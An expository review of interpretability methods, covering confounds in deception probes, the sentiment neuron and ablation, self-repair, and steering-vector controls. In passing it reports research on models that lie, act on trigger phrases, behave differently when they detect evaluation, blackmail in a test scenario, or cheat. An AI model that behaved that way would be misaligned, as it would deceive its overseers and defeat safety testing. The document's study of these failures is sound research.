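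Transfer to a new topic is much weaker evidence if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about history scored perfectly on geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that began with a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the difference between the prompts.

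A harder problem is knowing which responses are deceptive. If a model is trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, the misbehaviour could be strategic deception or something closer to a reflex, and the difference depends on beliefs and goals that nobody can observe directly. Label errors also distort accuracy. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 80%. A probe that detects the request to lie scores 100% if the labels only record which prompts asked for a lie.

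Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to serve as examples of lying don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which is a basic requirement for such examples. The researchers trained 13 new ones and looked for evidence of the contrary belief in the models' written reasoning. They also tested 31 open models that were prompted to lie, and all four of their detectors worked better on the more capable of these. On the models trained to lie, the two activation probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

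Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception.

### Building sets that reverse the confounds

A confound is a feature that varies along with the concept in the training data. The cases above suggest a procedure for testing any probe, not only one for truth:

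1. Define the concept, including how to label awkward cases such as role-play.
2. List the features that go together with it in the training data, such as polarity, likelihood, length, prompt format and compliance.
3. For each feature, build a test set in which its relationship to the concept is reversed.
4. Train on one set, fix the direction and threshold, and test on all the others.
5. Report the lowest score beside the average.

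Suppose a researcher collects 500 true and 500 false statements about geography. Most of the false ones were made by inserting "not" into true sentences, so 450 of them are negated, while 450 of the true ones are affirmative. A probe that has learned only polarity (whether a statement is negated) classifies every affirmative statement as true and every negated one as false, and gets 900 of the 1,000 right. A control with shuffled labels would not reveal this problem, because polarity does predict the labels in this dataset. The results on new statements would be as follows:

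| Test set | True, affirmed | True, negated | False, affirmed | False, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, same mix | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Chemistry, same mix | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| History, same mix | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Geography, balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Geography, reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The probe transfers perfectly to chemistry and history. Its average accuracy is 66%, which a mediocre truth probe could also reach, but its lowest score of 10% shows that it has learned polarity. The researcher can then retrain it with all four types equally common, so that polarity no longer predicts the label, and move on to the next feature on the list.

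The lowest of several test scores can understate a probe's accuracy. If a probe's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten sets of 100 statements, the lowest of the ten results will typically be about 85% by chance. Larger sets reduce this effect. The training and test sets need to contain different statements. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses 6 to 12 transcripts for each of about 450 statements, and puts all the transcripts for a given statement in the same set. It also tests its probes on other kinds of lies, though not every kind is available for every model.

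Some rival features are hard to reverse. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Testing on popular misconceptions would separate the two, but only if the model has the right answer. Von Klinski and colleagues check this by asking the model each question five times under the normal assistant prompt and discarding questions with wrong answers. This works for facts people can verify, but a statement whose truth nobody knows has no label to test against. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people would most like to use such a probe on these statements.

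## Removing the unit: the sentiment neuron and what ablation shows

Even if a probe passes all of these tests, the network may not use the information. Ablation can help settle whether it does, but the result depends heavily on where researchers remove the unit from, as the history of the sentiment neuron shows.

### One neuron for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model was an LSTM with 4,096 neurons, a network that read text one character at a time and carried its activations forward as a running memory. It learned only to predict the next character, without sentiment labels.

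Radford and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to judge sentiment from the model's activations at the end of a text, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The classifier used surprisingly few neurons, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, which led the team to a single one. On long film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on that neuron alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons. They concluded that the neuron held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

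The researchers also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text. At +1, the model produced text like "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it mostly produced complaints, with some favourable phrases such as "Great little item". This suggests that the model uses the neuron when it generates text. But the evidence consists of about ten printed samples, with no measure of their tone and no comparison with fixing other neurons.

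### The 2019 retest

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest trained new classifiers on the same model's activations, with and without the sentiment neuron. They used sentences from film reviews (SST and MR), product reviews (CR) and the IMDB reviews.

| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
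| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron raised the classifier's accuracy on SST by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000. This gain is too small to support Donnelly and Roegiest's suggestion that the neuron hinders the classifier.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most were more accurate on SST than the sentiment neuron alone. A random set of 100 has a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so nearly all of these classifiers didn't use it. The model must therefore store a good deal of information about sentiment in other neurons.

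This doesn't contradict the original accuracy figures, because the sentiment neuron and the other neurons can contain the same information. On IMDB, where guessing would score 50%, the neuron alone keeps about 98% of the full classifier's advantage over guessing, and on SST it keeps about 92%. Radford and colleagues were roughly right about how much sentiment information the neuron contains, but wrong if they meant that the other neurons contain little.

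In the retest, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence also cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, while a classifier that used activations averaged over the whole text still got 89.13%. The final activations therefore mostly reflect the latest words, which raises a question about the label "sentiment neuron". Radford and colleagues themselves say their neuron tracks *local* sentiment, which is a narrower claim than saying it encodes a review's verdict.

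Similar neurons have appeared in other training runs. Donnelly and Roegiest found one when they retrained the model, as did a team at NVIDIA, although its sign was reversed in both cases. Denk (2018), in slides for a bachelor's thesis, reports that no sentiment unit emerged from training on 0.2 million reviews. This is weak evidence that the neuron needs a lot of data to develop.

### Removing a neuron from the classifier or from the model

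Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the *classifier's* inputs. The language model still ran with the neuron in place, so their 2019 table can't show that the neuron is unimportant to the language model. In an LSTM, each neuron's activation influences the others at the next character, so the remaining neurons may have got some of their information about sentiment from the one left out.

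Retraining the classifier also hides how much it had relied on the missing neuron. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues measured this effect in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They trained a classifier to identify parts of speech from a translation model's activations and ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier. The classifier was 93.5% accurate on English when it used all the neurons. They then kept only some neurons, either setting the rest to zero in the existing classifier or training a new classifier on the neurons they kept.

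| Neurons kept | Existing classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

A classifier retrained on the neurons that the original classifier relied on least still reached 80.6% accuracy. Zeroing neurons therefore shows which ones an existing classifier depends on, but retraining is needed to find out what information the remaining neurons contain.

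Neither shows what the translation model depends on, so Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the model itself. This time they ranked the neurons by how closely each one's activations matched those of some neuron in a separately trained model. Removing the top 50 lowered the translations' BLEU score, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Removing neurons in order of their importance for parts of speech did less damage than removing them in the cross-model order, so a neuron's weight in a classifier is an imperfect guide to its importance in the model.

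The equivalent test of the sentiment neuron would hold it at its average value while the language model reads reviews, then measure how much worse the model predicts the next character. If the neuron encodes sentiment, predictions should worsen most where sentiment matters, such as after "The product was", and more than when other neurons with similarly variable activations are held at their averages. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest report this experiment.

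### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe to read the property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict missing words. They did not retrain BERT, so its later computations could use only what remained.

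Removing part-of-speech information seriously hurt BERT's performance, but removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, even though probes could decode it accurately. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property would hurt performance.

Amnesic probing can require removing hundreds of directions, which may harm a model whatever those directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The method also removes only what linear probes can read, so BERT may still be using the property in another form even if its predictions hardly change.

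### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction rather than a neuron in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They used five methods to find it from simple invented film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction.

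The direction responds to more than emotive words. In 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", Tigges and colleagues compared the negated word's score in GPT-2's first and tenth layers. The score changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction.

To test whether Pythia 2.8B uses the direction, they removed it at every token and layer while the model classified SST reviews. They had kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its starting accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 62% without the direction. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

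This is much stronger evidence of use than anyone has reported for the original neuron. Still, a random direction is a weak control. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/2,560 of the variation in activations, so removing it changes very little. A stronger control would be a direction that accounts for as much of the variation as the sentiment direction but encodes something else.

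Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, while replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average for commas lowered it by 19. Almost everything the commas contributed to the task therefore seems to lie along this direction. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be storing information there about the words that came before.

Tigges and colleagues also swapped scores along each direction they tested between favourable and unfavourable SST phrases in Pythia 1.4B. The best direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the difference between averages and 0.6% for a random direction. The best direction was trained to change the output when swapped, so its advantage partly reflects that training. The results also come from the best-performing layers. They acknowledge that they may have found the main component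 of several sentiment directions rather than one universal direction.

### Do selective neurons matter?

Meanwhile, researchers who worked on images were arguing about whether neurons with clear meanings matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

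Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how the damage correlated with the units' selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

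Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points, or 46 of the 200 test images in that class, and accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points.

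The two sides also disagree about how well selectivity predicts this kind of damage. Zhou and colleagues call it a good predictor of a unit's largest effect on any class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the strength of the correlation at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. Two of them worked on the original study, but their description seems fair because many highly selective units had little effect on any class.

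In another reply, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) examined the practice of pooling neurons across layers. They removed neurons cumulatively, because removing one often has no visible effect when others duplicate it. Across whole networks, they too found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance, but within individual layers, the more selective neurons generally mattered more.

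This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points. Two neurons in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons, higher selectivity seems to go with a smaller loss. Later layers do tend to be more selective and more redundant. In one layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify images, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy.

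The paradox can't fully explain the difference, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship in the later ones. Some of the difference may come from batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues used it in their image networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way.

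Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to *learn* selective units, which ablation can't show. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting. Even the most selective directions the researchers could find in the low-selectivity networks were less selective than without the penalty, so the networks had not simply moved selectivity from single units to other directions.

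So image classifiers can do without much of their selectivity if they are trained without it. But Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give good evidence that a network that has already learned selective units needs them. They ranked 512 units in a place-recognition network by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

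| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other places (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% |
| Top 20 | 53.5% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered the network's accuracy across all 365 places by only 0.7 points. Bau and colleagues chose the units on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, so the result isn't an artefact of picking the worst cases. But they chose the units by their effect and only afterwards looked at what they represented. The result therefore shows that a few units matter for each class, but not that a label such as "snow" would have predicted which ones.

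Their experiment with an image generator does test the labels. They identified units that were active where the generator drew trees, then removed 20 of them. More than half of the tree area in its pictures of churches disappeared, while other objects stayed intact. The generator also filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

### What to put in place of the missing activation

Removing a unit really means giving it another value, and each choice of value can create its own damage.

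| Replacement | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple, and normal for units that are usually inactive | Can be far outside the range of a unit that is always active |
| The unit's average | Keeps its typical contribution | May be a value that the unit never takes |
| Its value on another, randomly chosen input | Always a value that the unit really produces | Can add misleading information from the other input |

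Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Its average is 1, which it never outputs, so zero is the more natural replacement. If a neuron always outputs 9 or 11, replacing its output with the average of 10 changes it much less than replacing it with zero. Resampling always uses a value that the neuron does output, but that value may not fit with the activations around it. The value also varies from draw to draw, so researchers need to average the results over many draws.

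Experiments haven't shown that either zeros or averages are the better replacement in general. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did significantly more damage than zeros in their CIFAR-10 networks, but Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which averages did slightly less. If a unit seems important only under one kind of replacement, the damage may come from the replacement rather than the loss of information.

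### When the network compensates

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers, which move information between tokens, from a language model while it recalled facts. Another layer often compensated for the loss, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, so it might be expected to train a network to work with missing parts.

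Suppose a component adds 3 points to the model's score for the correct word. If removing it lowers the score by only 1.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models on ordinary text, even when only a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) was removed. The repair was incomplete and varied from head to head.

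Some self-repair may simply be a side effect of rescaling. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before later layers use them, so if removing a component shrinks the total activation, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. The 2024 study attributes part of self-repair to this step, and part to a small set of neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

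*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score and a later "counterweight" responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The 1-point difference arises because the counterweight has stopped subtracting, although it looks as if another component has made up for part of the loss.

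The paper varies the degree of removal and studies how the effect changes. In the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, which Mahale also used, all seven heads that fitted the paper's rule were counterweights. Unlike a counterweight, a backup can do the unit's job, so the distinction matters for a claim about the unit's role. Gradual removal could help to tell the two apart. If a counterweight's effect is proportional to the output of the head being removed, halving that output halves the effect, whereas a backup might contribute only once the head is almost gone.

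Another way to find backups is to remove the main component and then see which other components become more important. For the sentiment neuron, the obvious candidates are the other neurons Donnelly and Roegiest found that predicted sentiment about as well on their own. If removing the sentiment neuron from the language model did little harm, removing it together with those neurons would help show whether they had been compensating for its loss.

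## Steering along a direction

Steering tests how a model's output changes when researchers add more of a direction to its activations, while ablation measures what the model loses without that direction. Adding a sentiment direction can make Llama write more favourable reviews, but this doesn't show that Llama itself represents sentiment along that direction, because other directions may have the same effect.

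Suppose that in the three-neuron network from the film example, the later layers use only an activation's score on (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding the difference between the two reviews, (1.0, −1.5, 1.0), raises that score by 1.4. Adding (1.0, 0, 1.0) or (1.0, 7.0, 1.0) raises it by the same amount, because the later layers ignore the middle neuron. The output is therefore the same whichever of the three vectors is added. Statisticians call a vector like this non-identifiable, meaning that several values fit the observations equally well.

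### How many vectors have the same effect?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument for language models in general. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A small push of strength α along a vector *v* changes the logits by approximately αJ*v*, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each dimension of the activation. If a vector *v*₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that J*v*₀ = 0, then J(*v* + *v*₀) = J*v*, so adding *v*₀ to the steering vector leaves this approximate change the same. If the null space has even one dimension, infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

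The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the concept, and that some directions affect the output. It also assumes that no extra constraint, such as sparsity, singles out one vector. Because J differs from prompt to prompt, the proof also requires a single direction that does not change the later layers' output on any prompt.

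Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space of J indirectly, by counting the dimensions along which activations vary over 200 prompts. They find only 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. But 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so more than 95% of the space would show no variation whatever the network did. Pushing activations along a dimension where they rarely vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not proved that the null space coincides with the space where activations don't vary.

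Their main experiment covered five traits, including sentiment and formality. They compared text steered with *v* to text steered with *v* plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. They did not steer with the perpendicular vector alone. The trait scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen 2.5 3B, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. The altered vectors therefore worked nearly as well, but the alteration may have been too small to matter. If *v* has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees.

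When the perpendicular vector was as long as *v*, adding it changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as *v* did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as support, because *replacing* *v* with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more. We would expect that of any random vector, since replacing *v* also removes its effect. For formality in Llama, *v* moved the logits by 119 and the added vector moved them by 64. If the two effects are perpendicular, a replacement should move the logits by √(119² + 64²), or about 135, and the measured value was 137.

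They also compared *v* with the direction along which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar scores. This test compares the vectors only with each other, so two vectors that barely steered would pass it.

These problems don't change the logical point that output alone cannot single out one vector. It is less clear how many very different vectors work equally well in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) offers more natural evidence, from Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed on the same datasets.

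Researchers can narrow the choice of direction by looking at activations as well as output. In the three-neuron example, (1.0, 7.0, 1.0) steers perfectly but is a poor match for the difference between the two reviews' activations. Controls can rule out simpler explanations for a change in the output, but they can't remove the remaining ambiguity.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size would do the same |
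| Directions for other concepts, built in the same way | Any difference between real texts would do the same |
| A range of strengths, in both signs | The effect exists only at one setting, or both signs simply disrupt the model |
| Results for every example | A good average hides examples that moved the wrong way |
| Fluency and unrelated tasks | The push damages the model generally |
| Held-out prompts | The researcher fitted the strength or layer to the test prompts |

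### Random and unrelated directions

The first two comparisons are fair only if the vectors are equally long. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) rescales each vector to length 1, then multiplies it by α times the length of the activation it is added to. At α = 0.1, every added vector is a tenth as long as the activation.

Random directions are as weak a control for steering as for ablation. A vector for another concept is a stricter control because it comes from real differences between texts.

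*Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, to become harmful more broadly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 3.5 27B with a vector derived from insecure code caused this, with misalignment rates of 23% and 35% on two sets of harmful requests. A control vector, derived from secure code in the same way, produced no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and all but one of the answers were coherent. However, the experimenters did not rescale the vectors to equal length, so the control vector may have had less effect partly because it was shorter.

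The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, got a much less reassuring result. It was replicating an Anthropic experiment on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models that notice a test may behave better than they otherwise would. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features and with contrasts such as "fiction" versus "real scenario", and the model then mentioned being tested less often.

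The institute's team tried this approach on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a fictional scenario where the model could commit blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a machine-written news summary of the team's online post about its findings, describes a control vector made from two sentences, one about placing a book on the bottom shelf and one about the top shelf. This vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" eliminated it, and the model often wrote that it was being evaluated.

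The summary gives no rates, so it is hard to judge how close the two effects were. According to the summary, the team also tracked performance on mathematics and tool-use tests to check that steering had not badly damaged the model. General damage would not easily explain why positive and negative steering had opposite effects. A vector from one pair of sentences may reflect many accidental differences besides the position of a book, and the team added its vectors at all layers at once, which gives those differences more chances to affect the results.

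Using many unrelated vectors as a baseline is better than rejecting them as unsuitable, as Smith's summary does. The summary is right that a single unrelated vector is not a neutral control, because its effect may be large and in either direction. But the shelf vector still worked as a control, because it showed that a large effect need not be specific to evaluation awareness. With 19 unrelated vectors, the evaluation vector would need a larger effect than all of them to reach *p* = 0.05, by the same formula as for random networks.

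If the evaluation vector doesn't stand out from that group, its effect may still come from lower evaluation awareness, but the experiment can't show this. According to the summary, the team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more evidence.

Another approach is to train a model so that researchers know in advance which behaviour steering should change. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently when it detects an evaluation, for instance by adding type hints to its Python code. A steering vector made it act as if it were deployed. Checking for a known change in this way is a more specific test than checking for a change in blackmail, which could have many causes.

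### Strength and sign

If a direction encodes sentiment, pushing further along it should make text more favourable, and pushing the other way should make it less so. Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this expectation can fail badly. He trained one direction to steer a language model towards four different tasks, each at its own strength. For example, it might produce negative sentiment at one strength and something unrelated at another. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third.

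One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas researchers usually take a difference between average activations. He replies that averages are no more natural and that optimised vectors steer better. His result proves that such directions exist, but not that a typical sentiment direction is one of them. It does mean that success at one strength is weak evidence of what the same direction does at others.

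Testing both signs can also reveal that opposite interventions have the same effect. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* reports that ablating an SAE feature and injecting it both made a model cheat more. A researcher who had tried only injection might have concluded that the feature promotes cheating, while one who had tried only ablation might have concluded the opposite. In the same study, steering with an emotion vector increased or decreased cheating depending on the sign, but so did steering with an authorisation vector, so even this pattern doesn't identify a unique cause of cheating.

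The effect of steering with a given sign can also depend on the situation. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to build a vector from "a human will review this" to "an automated grader will". Steering towards the automated grader made a model behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering towards the human made it behave better. In a blackmail scenario, the only effect was that steering towards the automated grader made the model behave slightly better.

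A difference vector also doesn't show which side of the contrast causes the effect. A reply to the same post tested a separate vector for human grading, and steering towards it reduced misbehaviour too. The original effect may therefore have come partly from moving away from the human rather than towards the machine.

### What an average can hide

Suppose steering shifts the score for the desired answer by +2 on six examples and by −1 on the other four. The average shift is (6 × 2 − 4 × 1)/10 = +0.8, which suggests success even though 40% of the examples moved the wrong way. The same average could come from two examples that shifted by +4 and eight that didn't move.

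Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that such reversals were common in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 datasets, most of them about a model's opinions or personality. Each example was a question with two possible answers, and they measured the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other. For each example, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope is the example's steerability, and a negative slope means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the examples had negative slopes.

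Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A", and others when it was labelled "B". Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No". These biases appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

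*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* shows the same pattern in a dataset about gun rights, where a smoothly rising average hid many reversed examples. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Reporting the share of reversed examples is even more useful, since a high variance could come from examples that all moved the right way by different amounts. The post also warns against testing one explanation after another for the variation.

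Braun's thesis helps explain why some behaviours are hard to steer. A steering vector is usually the average of many activation differences, one for each pair of prompts. Steering was more reliable where these differences pointed in similar directions, and where the two kinds of example were well separated along the resulting vector. The average of the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), for example, is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with either. A researcher can check how closely the differences align before steering.

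### Fluency, new prompts and the comparison with prompting

Steering can add a concept to a model's text while making the text worse, as when a model steered toward positivity repeats "wonderful" endlessly. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model give each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down more than it does an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.0.

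The benchmark tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. They chose the best strength using five of the instructions and reported results on the other five. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC, chance 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
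| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. This was discouraging for steering as an engineering method, but it doesn't settle what the directions represent, since a prompt also works through the model's activations. The gap between the detection and steering columns is more relevant to that question. The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst at steering, a mismatch like the one Agarwal and colleagues found in Phi-4. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering.

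The SAE scores may be unfairly low because the concepts came from automatic feature labels, which often miss what a feature responds to. Instruction following also got worse with every method as steering strength increased, so a claim that steering has no side effects needs to specify the strength.

Held-out prompts of the same kind are a weak test of a steering vector. Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Their vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a problem because people most want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

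In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of building vectors on four open models. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires about risk and while it performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the task behavior. Showing that a vector makes a model describe itself as cautious is therefore weak evidence that the vector controls how cautiously the model acts.

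### The contrast set in introspection experiments

Some researchers use steering to study whether models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected vectors for known concepts and asked models about their internal states. The models sometimes detected an injected concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

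A researcher builds such a vector by recording the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about trumpets" and subtracting the average activation for a set of other words. *Who else is steering* examines how much the results depend on this contrast set, which contained 100 words in Lindsey's experiment. Suppose the activation for "trumpets" is (4, 3, 1) and the first neuron responds to music. If the contrast set contains ordinary nouns and averages (1, 1, 1), the vector is (3, 2, 0). If it contains only musical instruments and averages (4, 1, 1), the vector is (0, 2, 0), which has no musical component. A model might report "music" after the first injection and something else after the second, although both vectors are labeled "trumpets".

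A reply to the post suggests that larger contrast sets would become more alike. That should hold for sets drawn from the same pool of words, but the average of a thousand instruments will still differ from the average of a thousand ordinary nouns. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* measured how stable a vector about concealment was across subsets of the same prompt pairs. In MiniMax-M2.5, vectors from 5 pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.79 with the vector from all the pairs, and vectors from 40 pairs had 0.98. These figures are somewhat inflated because each subset is part of the full set.

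The contrast set is one of several open questions about these experiments. *Introspection or entropy?* tested open models at seven depths and five strengths, and subtracted how often each model claimed to notice something when nothing had been injected. This control is necessary, but it doesn't rule out that an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question and then to mention the injected word. Asking unrelated yes-or-no questions during the injection would help test for this.

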